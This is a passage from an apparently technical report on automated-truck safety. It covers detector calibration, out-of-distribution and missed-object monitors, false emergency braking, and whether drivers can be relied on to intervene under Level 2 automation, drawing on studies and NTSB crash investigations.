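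Softmax compares the logits only with one another. It doesn't take into account how many similar images the training data contained, and its scores add up to 1 even for an object that belongs to none of the classes.

### Calibration and its measurement

A detector is calibrated when its scores match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct (*Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a 2026 survey of detectors in changed conditions).

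The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into M bins by confidence. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of correct predictions, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions:

ECE = (n₁/N) · |acc₁ − conf₁| + … + (n_M/N) · |acc_M − conf_M|

Here n₁ is the number of predictions in the first bin, N is the total, acc₁ is the share that are correct, and conf₁ is their average confidence. For 100 detections, the calculation could look like this:

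| Confidence bin | Detections | Average confidence | Share correct | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 |
| Total | 100 | | | 0.07 |

A score can have a low ECE and still be useless as a trigger. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives a confidence of 60% has an ECE of zero, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The AUROC measures that separation as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

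Developers can correct an overconfident model by temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant. Dividing by 2 lowers the confidence in "car" from 94% to 74% and leaves the answer unchanged. Developers choose the constant using labelled images, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* points out that this method assumes the images the system receives in use come from the same distribution. A constant chosen on images of daytime highways may be too small for unlit roads.

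### Why confidence can stay high far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed mathematically why some networks remain confident on inputs far from their training data, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Many networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the whole network is a function made of linear pieces.

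If we multiply an input by an increasingly large number t, it eventually stays within one piece, where every logit changes linearly with t. Suppose the "car" logit there exceeds the "background" logit by 2t. With only these two classes, the confidence in "car" rises from 88% at t = 1 to 99.995% at t = 5, although the input has moved further from anything in the training data.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that camera images limit this effect because pixel values have a maximum. Darkness also makes pixel values smaller, so the theorem doesn't by itself explain a confident error on an unlit road. But it shows that developers can't assume confidence will fall as inputs become less familiar.

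Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence far from the training data, with little effect on their normal accuracy. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class whose score exceeds the others far from the training data. These methods are not enough for the freight truck, because a dark road is only moderately different from a bright one.

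### Calibration of driving models in bad conditions

Mahin and colleagues calculated ECE for their five detectors trained on clear daytime images. The table compares each detector's ECE with the share of people it missed.

| Detector | ECE, clear day | ECE, night | People missed, clear day | People missed, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.014 | 55% | 75% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.014 | 46% | 68% |
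| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.014 | 45% | 64% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.256 | 41% | 61% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 | 45% | 69% |

The three YOLO detectors were slightly better calibrated at night than by day, although they missed far more people at night. Missed people do not affect ECE, which covers only the boxes that a detector outputs. ECE also depends on which of those boxes researchers include. Thousands of boxes with scores near zero, nearly all of them wrong, will pull ECE towards zero.

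In 2024, Kuzucu and colleagues proposed measuring calibration only on the bounding boxes a deployed system would keep. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) summarises their results on street images with artificial fog. Recalibrating the detector's confidence cut its calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0, but the detector still located objects less accurately than it did without fog.

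Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, have similar problems. Some developers want to use them for driving decisions. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on images with artificial glare, fog, motion blur and obstructions on the lens. The table gives results for questions about street scenes, first with clean images and then with glare.

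| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% → 29.5% | 49.5% → 63.4% | 67.0% → 60.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% → 29.8% | 54.7% → 63.3% | 63.5% → 55.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% → 37.2% | 29.5% → 40.4% | 64.7% → 52.1% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% → 36.4% | 23.8% → 22.0% | 61.6% → 54.9% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% → 45.1% | 19.1% → 21.9% | 51.7% → 55.2% |

If Qwen was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 92% on clean images and 93% in glare, even though its accuracy was more than 12 percentage points lower in glare. In that case, a confidence threshold would hardly have reacted to the glare. Alpamayo, which NVIDIA built for driving, had the best accuracy and the lowest ECE, but its AUROC on clean images was close to chance.

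The AUROC figures use a separate uncertainty score that is also based on how much the relevant parts of the image contributed to the answer. This score still separated right from wrong answers poorly in glare. Mammen and colleagues also tried highlighting the relevant image regions before the model answered. On questions from French driving theory tests, this raised Alpamayo's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points but made its confidence less reliable. The models answered questions rather than driving, so the results don't show how often a vehicle would brake wrongly.

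Results in robotics are somewhat more encouraging. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) covers models that turn images and instructions into movements. Averaging a model's confidence over several wordings of the same instruction consistently reduced its calibration error. Varying the wording may not help much when the difficulty is a dark image.

### A missed object has no confidence score

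If an object detector misses a stopped car, it outputs no box for the car, so there is no low confidence score to trigger an alarm. The braking software receives the same output as it would on an empty road. An ordinary object detector also doesn't output its confidence that a lane is empty. The worked example, in which the truck's model gave 97% confidence that the lane was empty, assumes that the developers also trained the model to recognise free road.

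Taylor and colleagues write that "a miss leaves no trace at run time". They cite a 2023 study by Oksuz and colleagues in which a detector trained on one driving dataset missed 58% of the objects in another, while 13% of its detections were wrong. Most of its errors were therefore missed objects, which have no confidence score.

Tracking software can help a system notice that its detector has missed an object, but only if the detector found that object earlier. Otherwise, there is no track to compare with the detector's output. In a case described in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker keeps a track of a stopped car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. During the first nine misses, the system can at least register that the tracker's and detector's outputs differ.

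The detector may also have produced a low-confidence box for the car and discarded it, in which case a lower threshold would recover it. Taylor and colleagues tested this with YOLOv8x and a limit of 20% on missed objects. With a threshold that met the limit on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Lower thresholds brought the miss rate back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image, far too many for a truck to brake for.

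They set these thresholds by conformal risk control, a method that gives a statistical guarantee. It chooses the highest threshold at which the average miss rate R on n labelled images satisfies:

n/(n + 1) · R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 images and a limit α of 20%, the measured miss rate can be at most 19.2%. The guarantee holds on average for new images from the same conditions. If a system uses one threshold for clear weather and another for fog, the guarantee also depends on estimating the weather correctly, and Taylor and colleagues' camera-based weather estimators failed to isolate fog.

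They also propose letting developers set how bad a missed object is relative to a false detection. If a miss is λ times as bad, the system should keep any box whose probability p of being real satisfies p · λ ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ 1/(1 + λ). When λ is 99, the system keeps every box with a probability of at least 1%. The rule needs well-calibrated probabilities, and its evaluation is still being planned.

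### Monitors that look for missed objects

A separate monitor can check a detector's internal activity for signs that it has missed an object. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried this in *TRIM* with a lidar detector on nuScenes. They counted a frame as a failure if the detector missed any road user up to 50 m ahead and within 5.5 m to either side.

The detector's own highest confidence score had an AUROC of 43.6%, worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects, and so have higher top scores. Their best monitor analysed four frames in sequence and reached 70.4%.

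| Share of failures the monitor catches | False alarms on good frames |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

The monitor adds very little computing time, but its 50 m range is about half the distance the freight truck needs to stop from highway speed.

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to recognise photographs in which a detector misses a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general image model, and rejects the photograph if the two differ too much. They set the threshold so that the monitor would reject 5% of the photographs in which the detector had found everyone.

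Without the monitor, the detector found 64.3% of people. In the photographs the monitor accepted, it found 84.5%. Three general methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs raised the figure only to about 65%. The test used everyday photographs instead of road scenes, and the detector still missed 15.5% of people in the accepted photographs. Even so, the comparison shows that looking for unfamiliar images is a poor substitute for looking for missed people, because an image's familiarity does not determine whether the detector will work on it.

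### Detecting out-of-distribution inputs

An OOD detector gives each input a score for unfamiliarity and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. There are three common ways to calculate it:

| Method | Sign that an input is unfamiliar | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | The highest class score is low | An overconfident model gives a high score anyway |
| Feature distance | The model's internal features are far from those of the training images | Harmless differences also increase the distance |
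| Ensemble | Several separately trained models disagree | Models trained on similar data can make the same mistake |

Feature-distance methods differ in how they measure distance. Euclidean distance treats all features alike. Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much each feature normally varies and which ones vary together:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of features for the new input, μ is their average in the training data, and S is their covariance matrix. An unusual combination of features can therefore give a large distance even if each feature is normal on its own.

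Ensembles need more computation because the vehicle has to run several models, and the models' disagreement can understate the uncertainty. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which an ensemble gave ranges for the edges of the box around each object. The ranges should have contained the true box 90% of the time but did so only 21% of the time. The test concerned the position of objects, not the detection of unfamiliar images.

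Researchers usually report an out-of-distribution detector's AUROC and its false alarm rate when it catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) compared three softmax-based methods on four image classifiers. One used the plain softmax score, one also altered the image slightly, and one added a probability that the object belonged to an unknown class.

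When the unfamiliar inputs came from Tiny ImageNet, a varied collection of photographs, catching 95% of them meant false alarms on 46% to 72% of familiar images. For street-view photographs of house numbers, the range was 10% to 67%. For random noise, the best combination of classifier and method had a false alarm rate of 0.5%, but one classifier had a rate above 97% with every method because it was usually more confident about noise than about real photographs. The images were small and the networks older, so the exact figures don't carry over to a truck, but the results show that an OOD detector has to be tested with the particular model it will monitor.

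### How often an alarm is right

When unfamiliar road is rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of road segments are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of them with false alarms on 5% of familiar segments. Over 10,000 segments:

| | Unfamiliar | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Alarms | 95 | 495 | 590 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are correct, or about 16%. If the false alarm rate were 46%, the lowest that Henriksson and colleagues measured for Tiny ImageNet, 2% would be correct. At 10%, their lowest rate for house numbers, about 8% would be. Missed objects are more common than unfamiliar roads, but most of the lidar monitor's alarms would also be false. About 15% of its test frames contained a missed object, so at the setting that catches 95% of them, 18% of its alarms would be correct.

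A much larger share of alarms is correct when unfamiliar conditions are common. If the freight truck spends 40% of its time in the dark, and its model was trained only on daytime data, 93% of the first detector's alarms would be correct. But a clock is a simpler way to identify night. An OOD detector is most valuable for conditions that nobody thought to list, and many of those are rare.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. If the segments are 1 km long and the truck averages 80 km/h, it gets about four false alarms an hour.

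| Response to an alarm | Effect of four false alarms an hour |
|---|---|
| Hard braking | Far above the illustrative limit of one unintended braking event per 100,000 hours |
| Handover to the driver | Four needless requests an hour |
| Slowing gently from 104 to 90 km/h | Some lost time, while the stopping distance falls from 99 m to 75 m |

To meet the limit for unintended braking, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about one familiar segment in 8 million. No published detector comes close. Using the detector to slow the truck gently is much more realistic, and the lower speed helps considerably if the truck meets a stopped car.

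### OOD detectors for a motor and a simulated town

Scholz and colleagues tested four OOD detectors on the network that estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor. Two measure how far an input is from the training data, and two estimate how common similar inputs were in that data. The table gives the approximate share of inputs each detector flagged.

| Input | Desired share | Mahalanobis distance | Diagonal distance | Kernel density | Histogram |
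|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest constant offset | High | 20% | 5% | 50% | 65% |
| Largest time shift | High | 78% | 5% | 75% | 65% |
| Strongest random noise | High | 90% | 42% | 95% | 100% |
| Light load | Low | Under 45% | Under 35% | Under 75% | Under 90% |

The constant offset matters most because the network itself could perform badly with it. The histogram method detected it best, but may also have wrongly flagged most inputs under a light load. Scholz and colleagues adjusted the threshold separately for each kind of disturbance, which favours the detectors, since nobody knows in advance which disturbance a motor will encounter. They conclude that OOD detection alone "may not be sufficient" and recommend adding plausibility checks elsewhere in the system.

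The task is harder for camera images, which have millions of pixels, than for the motor, which has only a few input signals. In *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology with Volvo Cars, Chen and Wang (2025) built a monitor for simulated street scenes that measures the Euclidean distance between an image's features and those of the training images. The object detector's performance fell as this distance grew, a relationship that such a monitor depends on.

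The threshold of about 240 that Chen and Wang suggest was less convincing, because it would accept some images from a new town and reject others. Images from the training town had distances of about 180 to 200, images from other simulated towns 220 to 260, and unrelated images 260 to 280.

Chen and Wang tested the monitor on images close to this threshold. They measured detection accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the detected and true areas divided by their combined area. Removing the flagged images raised the mean IoU by 24.6%, from 0.0284 to 0.0354. An IoU of 0.0354 still means almost no overlap, so the detector was failing on the accepted images too. Chen and Wang didn't test the monitor on real roads, and they warn that a strict threshold could discard images the vehicle needs.

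### Checks that do not depend on the model's confidence

Engineers can also ignore the model's confidence and check its output against a simpler measurement. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) applies this idea to a network that estimates a car battery's remaining charge. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which in extreme cases leads to thermal runaway, a self-reinforcing rise in temperature.

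The design adds a monitor that contains no AI and blocks the network's estimate based on voltage and temperature. Engineers can develop the monitor with ordinary ISO 26262 methods and apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the network. This division works only if the monitor can intervene in every dangerous failure of the network. Otherwise, some of the safety requirements still apply to the network.

The researchers, from the Swedish institute RISE, then fed the network faulty data. The network receives voltage, current and temperature as 64-bit numbers. In each run, they fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for an entire discharge of the battery and compared the resulting estimates with those from correct data.

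Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimate, followed by current faults and then temperature faults. Yet fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data most, so the size of an input error didn't predict its effect on the estimate. The effect also depended on the battery's charge when the fault occurred. Fixing the 11th bit of the voltage at 1 caused large errors below about 44% charge. It had no effect when the battery was fairly full, because that bit was already 1, so a test on a full battery would have missed the problem.

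Simple checks would catch some of these faults. The network's inputs normally lie between 0 and 1. If the 11th bit sticks at 1, a reading of 0.4 becomes 1.6, which is out of range. If the 12th bit sticks at 0, the same reading becomes 0.2, which looks normal, so the monitor would need another measurement to find the error.

Skoglund and colleagues leave evaluation of the monitor to future work, so their experiments show why a monitor is needed but not how well this one performs. The monitor also relies on the same voltage and temperature signals as the network, so a faulty sensor could cause errors in both. The test data covered only discharging, but the most serious danger arises during charging.

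For the freight truck, the nearest equivalent is a radar that checks whether something is in the truck's path and how fast the gap is closing. It could reveal a car that the camera model missed, which the model's confidence score can't do. But there is no limit on the road as clear as a battery's maximum voltage. Radar picks up echoes from bridges and signs, so the developers have to filter them out, and the filter may remove a stopped car or let a harmless object through.

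### False emergency braking on a Kentucky overpass

A braking system can repeatedly react wrongly to the same place. In August 2025, Daimler Truck North America warned truck owners about an overpass near Louisville where southbound trucks with its Detroit Assurance system may wrongly detect a hazard and brake automatically (*Detroit Assurance Kentucky Interstate 71 Road Hazard*, 2025). The company traced the problem to a feature that the northbound side lacks and asked the state transport authority to resolve it. Its engineers think the problem probably affects other systems too.

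Daimler Truck North America doesn't say whether a trained model was involved, so the case can't count as evidence about AI errors in particular. The company also doesn't identify the sensor or give the number of false braking events. The case still makes Plus's hypothetical example of a truck braking for a shadow more plausible, because a harmless feature of the road can evidently trigger emergency braking in a production truck.

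A detector that measures only how unusual an image is might not help here, because the overpass could score as ordinary.

The company recommends avoiding the overpass until the authority resolves the problem. It says the right-hand lane may be the least likely to set off the braking, and tells drivers in the other two lanes to be ready to override it.

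## Whether the driver can be counted on to step in

If the freight truck's camera model misses a stopped car and no monitor detects the error, only the driver can prevent the collision. The truck's C2 controllability rating for daytime highway driving holds only if at least 90% of drivers would prevent it.

### What a controllability rating assumes

Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes*, traces carmakers' idea of controllability to DRIVE, a group of European research projects of the early 1990s. DRIVE defined it as the likelihood that the person in danger would control the situation before it became an accident. Most controllability ratings still come from experts who know the function and how the vehicle handles. Monkhouse finds this workable in an industry that has changed its products slowly and kept much the same driver's controls for a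 century.

She identifies three assumptions behind these ratings. The first is that the driver is always in control of the vehicle and responsible for it. The second is that the driver is part of the control loop and therefore knows what the vehicle and the surrounding traffic are doing. The third is that a system that detects its own failure shuts down and leaves the driver to carry on.

An engine controller fits these assumptions well. Engineers can require that the car never exceeds the acceleration the driver demands by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than a second. A driver who feels a surge of that size will release the accelerator pedal.

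At Level 2, the driver of the freight truck is still responsible but may not be watching the traffic. If the system misses a car, the truck doesn't surge, and the system can't shut down in response to an error it hasn't detected.

### Testing controllability with drivers

Engineers can also measure controllability. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues describe a BMW test in which twenty people drove a car that simulated a hands-free Level 2 system on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat twice made the car drift towards the hard shoulder, once with an urgent warning and once without.

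Every driver regained control. In the 18 drives with usable video, they reacted in 0.42 to 1.44 seconds, and they were significantly faster with a warning. Some steered so sharply that the safety driver helped steady the car, and several let a wheel cross the lane marking.

Even if all 18 drivers succeed, the true success rate could be as low as about 85%, by the same calculation as for the truck's night encounters, and that would be C3. At 95% confidence, engineers need 29 successes without a failure to support C2 and 299 to support C1.

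The safety driver also triggered the drifts only when the participant was attentive and no other vehicle was close. This made the drives comparable, but the test measured only what attentive drivers can do and can't show how many drivers are attentive. In interviews afterwards, 8 of the 18 participants said the system was responsible for the driving, and 7 of those 8 had never used partial automation before.

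### Foreseeable misuse in the two standards

Becker and colleagues rated Level 2 lane centring separately for engaged and inattentive drivers. They assumed an engaged driver only for systems designed to keep the driver engaged. For other systems, they assumed foreseeable misuse and a driver who can't take over immediately.

Studies of how quickly drivers respond have produced very different results. In one, disengaged drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a lane departure warning, while others suggested that drivers need about 10 seconds to refocus on the road. At highway speed, a freight truck covers 20 m in 0.7 seconds and 290 m in 10 seconds.

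In a HARA, misuse can therefore worsen a malfunction's rating but isn't itself a hazard, which is why Salay and colleagues wanted a wider definition of hazard that covers complacency. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) gives misuse more attention, with separate clauses on analysing foreseeable misuse, on measures against it, and on handing control back to the driver.

The standard distinguishes direct from indirect misuse. Switching on the truck's system in a town is direct misuse, because it can set off the dangerous behaviour. Looking at a phone is indirect misuse, because it leaves the driver less able to respond.

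Safeguards against misuse can create new dangers. Becker and colleagues assumed that lane centring would switch off if the driver stopped paying attention, and their STPA showed that this could leave nobody steering.

### How reliability affects attention

Controllability also depends on how often the system fails, because drivers who rarely see a failure tend to watch less closely. If f is the share of trips with a dangerous failure and c is the share of failures that drivers catch, the share of trips that end in harm is:

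h = f · (1 − c)

Suppose the truck's system fails on one trip in 100 and drivers catch 99% of the failures. The developers then cut failures to one trip in 1,000, but drivers relax and catch only 85% of them.

| Trips per failure | Failures caught | Trips ending in harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 85% | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | None | 1 in 10,000 |

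Suppose a driving system fails once in 100 trips and drivers catch 99% of the failures. If an improved version fails once in 1,000 trips but drivers catch only 85% of the failures, it causes 50% more harm than the original. The improvement reduces harm only if drivers still catch more than 90% of the failures. A system that fails less than once in 10,000 trips is safer than the original even if the driver never intervenes. The danger comes before that point, when the system works well enough for drivers to stop watching but still needs them to step in.

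The same change raises the ASIL. Drivers who catch 99% of failures justify a controllability rating of C1, while drivers who catch 85% justify only C3. For a possibly fatal event in a common situation, this raises the ASIL from B to D. The ASIL rises even though the system fails less often, because safety depends more on the system when the driver does less.

The catch rates in the example are assumptions, but research supports the direction of the effect. ISO/TS 5283-1, *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025), notes that drivers may become less vigilant with a system that keeps its lane reliably and stay vigilant with one that often needs help. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites a 2025 study that compared two generations of one carmaker's system. Drivers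 did considerably more things unrelated to driving with the newer one, which steered for longer without a break.

### What drivers do under partial automation

People are poor at watching for rare events. According to ISO, drivers' ability to spot an infrequent visual target during partial automation can decline within 15 minutes. In recordings of 16 Tesla drivers, glances down and towards the centre console increased by 18% immediately after the drivers switched the system on, and the proportion of hands-off driving increased by 32%.

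Many drivers also misunderstand what their cars can do. NTSB cites a 2024 survey in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, questioned owners of three makes of car. Depending on the make, 12% to 52% were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving.

The most relevant evidence on missed braking is a test-track experiment that ISO describes. Of 76 participants, 21 hit an obstacle even though their eyes were on the road and their hands were on the wheel. They explained that they had trusted the car to avoid it. Only 72% avoided the obstacle, well below the 90% threshold under which a hazard is rated C3. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 82%.

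In the BMW test, by contrast, everyone succeeded. The kind of error may explain part of the difference. A car drifting out of its lane is visibly going wrong, but one approaching an obstacle without braking looks normal until it is almost too late. If so, the freight truck could be rated C2 for a slow lane departure and C3 for missed braking.

Even with a warning, the driver needs time to respond. In simulator studies, drivers took 1 to 3 seconds after a takeover request to grasp the wheel or press the brake, and regaining stable control could take longer. A freight truck driver who takes 3 seconds needs 171 m to stop from highway speed. Even in good light, the truck's model detects a stopped car only at 150 m, so a warning at that point would come too late for the driver to avoid the car by braking alone.

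Crash statistics are less alarming than the experiments. ISO reports that studies of crash records and insurance data found no effect of Level 2 systems on safety. NTSB cites one such study, in which IIHS found that Nissan and BMW models with partial automation didn't have lower crash rates than similar cars with only crash avoidance systems. The cars were 2013 to 2019 models, so the study provides little evidence about newer hands-free systems, which drivers may trust for longer.

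### Two BlueCruise crashes at night

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles on US highways while operating hands-free with BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. The NTSB investigated the crashes together.

| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 24 February 2024, 9:48 pm | 3 March 2024, 3:16 am |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone | 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone |
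| In the lane ahead | One stationary car | Two stationary cars |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |
| State of the Ford driver | Distracted, probably by the navigation display | Impaired by alcohol, and probably using a phone |
| Last known alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Recorded braking or evasive steering | None | None |

These circumstances are nearly the same as those of the freight truck's missed braking at night. Ford had designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, because it might otherwise brake for signs and bridges. Automatic emergency braking was a separate function and needed high confidence from the radar and camera together. In Philadelphia, the sensors detected the nearer car 0.4 seconds before impact, but with too little confidence to trigger braking.

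The NTSB found that over-reliance on the automation had led to the distraction in both crashes. It doesn't attribute the crashes to unfamiliarity with the system, although the owner's manual didn't mention the 65 mph limit. In each crash, a vehicle ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the stationary cars, so the obstacle was avoidable, though in Philadelphia the driver who swerved then lost control and hit the barriers.

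Ford told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". If so, a HARA limited to malfunctions would not cover either crash. Both would instead come under ISO 21448, as a combination of limited performance and foreseeable misuse. NHTSA, the US regulator, may yet reach a different view. It had three investigations into BlueCruise pending when NTSB issued its recommendations, according to the reporter David Shepardson.

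The two crashes show that a camera pointed at the driver doesn't always prevent over-reliance, though two cases are too few to establish what share of drivers would have reacted in time.

### Whether better monitoring restores controllability

Supporters of a C2 rating can reply that Ford's monitoring was weak and that stricter monitoring would have kept the drivers' attention on the road. The NTSB findings partly support this argument.

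Ford's system alerted drivers after they looked away from the road for 5 seconds straight, but a glance back of just 0.2 seconds restarted the count. In the last 5 seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and the system classified him as attentive throughout. For the Philadelphia crash, investigators had someone in a similar car look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system consistently recorded the person as looking through the windscreen.

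Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, has stricter requirements for its top ratings:

| Behaviour | Ford's 2022 system | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away from the road | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected at 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds for repeated short looks |
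| Phone at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, more than the 10-second limit. But he received two alerts in that time and looked away again after each. Stricter monitoring would probably have warned him earlier, but he might still not have noticed the car.

The timing is also demanding for a truck. An attentive driver needs 129 m. Looking away until a 3-second alert adds 87 m, and looking away until a 5-second alert adds 145 m. The car would therefore have to be visible from 216 m or 274 m away, which is possible on a straight road by day but not with dipped headlights.

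Driver monitoring could still change the controllability rating. Suppose attentive drivers avert 98% of collisions and inattentive ones avert 40%. If 24% of drivers are inattentive at the critical moment, 84% of all drivers avert the collision, which is C3. If monitoring halves the inattentive share to 12%, the figure rises to 91%, which is C2.

The calculation assumes that drivers who look at the road will act. In the test-track experiment, more than a quarter of them didn't. ISO's framework divides driver readiness into being physically and mentally available, being engaged in the driving task, and intending to intervene. A camera can check whether the eyes are open and where they point, but it can't detect that a driver is waiting for the truck to brake.

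The HARA procedure may also rule out using driver monitoring to justify a C2 rating. A HARA does not count safety mechanisms inside the item, and in the lane-centring study these included the driver-monitoring sensors. The definition of controllability that Becker and colleagues quote does allow for support from "external measures". On a strict reading, then, monitoring counts towards the rating only if it is outside the item, and the truck maker would have to show that it is independent and reliable enough.

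Drivers seem willing to accept monitoring. In *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025) surveyed 3,475 owners of Subaru cars with a camera that monitors the driver during ordinary driving. Of these, 87% usually kept it on, and 64% of those who used it said it made them safer drivers. Many complained of false alerts, but 37% of drivers who recalled such alerts had been using or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls, which is a real distraction.

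Only 1.7% of the owners invited completed the survey, and most respondents were men and over 60. The survey measured acceptance, not whether alerts prevent crashes.

### Hands on the wheel

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel is an older safeguard. UN Regulation 79, which many countries outside the United States apply, requires a visual warning after at most 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and an audible one after at most 30. The system must switch off no later than 30 seconds after the audible warning. At highway speed, the freight truck could travel 435 m before the visual warning and 1.7 km before the system switched off.

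Drivers often ignore the requirement. The NTSB cites a 2025 study of everyday driving in which drivers using a hands-on system received a warning every 3.2 miles on average. Before a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, the car detected steering input for only 25 seconds in 37 minutes of automated driving.

Holding the wheel helps most when the steering fails. In an experiment that ISO summarises, drivers with one hand on the wheel recovered much better from a sudden steering fault than those with both hands off. Holding the wheel helps less when the car fails to brake, since the test-track drivers had their hands on the wheel when they hit the obstacle.

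Engineers can also design the automation to keep the driver involved. Some systems let the driver share the steering, which makes the car follow the lane less precisely. NTSB cites research showing that this keeps drivers more engaged, because they can feel that the system isn't perfect. Developers would be accepting slightly worse automation so that the driver catches more of its failures.

### Rules for monitoring drivers

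ISO/TS 5283-1 harmonises terms and reviews research on driver monitoring at Level 2, but sets no technical requirements. It recommends examining what drivers do without monitoring, how far monitoring corrects their behaviour, how the whole system performs in realistic critical situations, and what happens on the road. A truck maker can use it to organise a case for C2, but can't claim C2 by complying with it.

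The EU requires drowsiness monitoring in cars, vans, trucks and buses, according to *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for Britain's vehicle standards agency. The EU has also required distraction warnings in new types of these vehicles since July 2024, and extended the requirement to all new vehicles in these categories in July 2026. UN Regulation 171, which covers "driver control assistance systems" such as those at Level 2, also requires distraction warnings.

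The United States has no equivalent standard. NTSB has asked NHTSA to require monitoring that counts repeated short glances and can tell a look at the road from a look at a phone. NTSB has also asked Ford to include this monitoring in its new vehicles.

### Car drivers and truck drivers

The BMW test, the Tesla recordings, the owner surveys and the BlueCruise investigations all concern cars. Truck drivers differ from car drivers in ways that could make them better or worse at supervising the system.

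Experience may correct false beliefs. In the BMW test, only 1 of 7 regular users of partial automation thought the system was responsible for the driving, compared with 7 of 11 newcomers. But drivers also learn from experience where the system usually works, and NTSB warns that they may then stop watching. The Ford in San Antonio had driven 11,970 miles, a distance that a freight truck driving 150,000 miles a year covers in about a month.

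ISO reports that long, monotonous driving can cause drowsiness within 20 to 30 minutes even without automation. In studies, automation made drivers drowsier when they were already short of sleep, but not when they were rested. Night shifts are therefore a concern, because the driver may be short of sleep and the truck's camera model performs worst in the dark.

Haulage companies can respond in ways that private owners can't. Many fit monitoring systems from other suppliers, which may alert a fleet manager as well as the driver. A call from the manager the next day comes too late to prevent a collision, but it may change the driver's habits.

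It is harder to establish how well these systems work with professional drivers. Suppliers and fleet operators told Deans and colleagues that the technology had improved greatly in two or three years, but that the industry had no agreed way to test and validate it. They expected no suitable standards within the next few years. A haulage company therefore can't readily compare two products, or use a supplier's detection rate to justify a controllability rating.

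### What a C3 rating would cost

Given the state of the evidence, the cautious choice for missed braking is C3, which gives ASIL D on the highway by day. The limit on random hardware failures is then ten times stricter than for ASIL C, and a supplier's existing ASIL C component may not be good enough.

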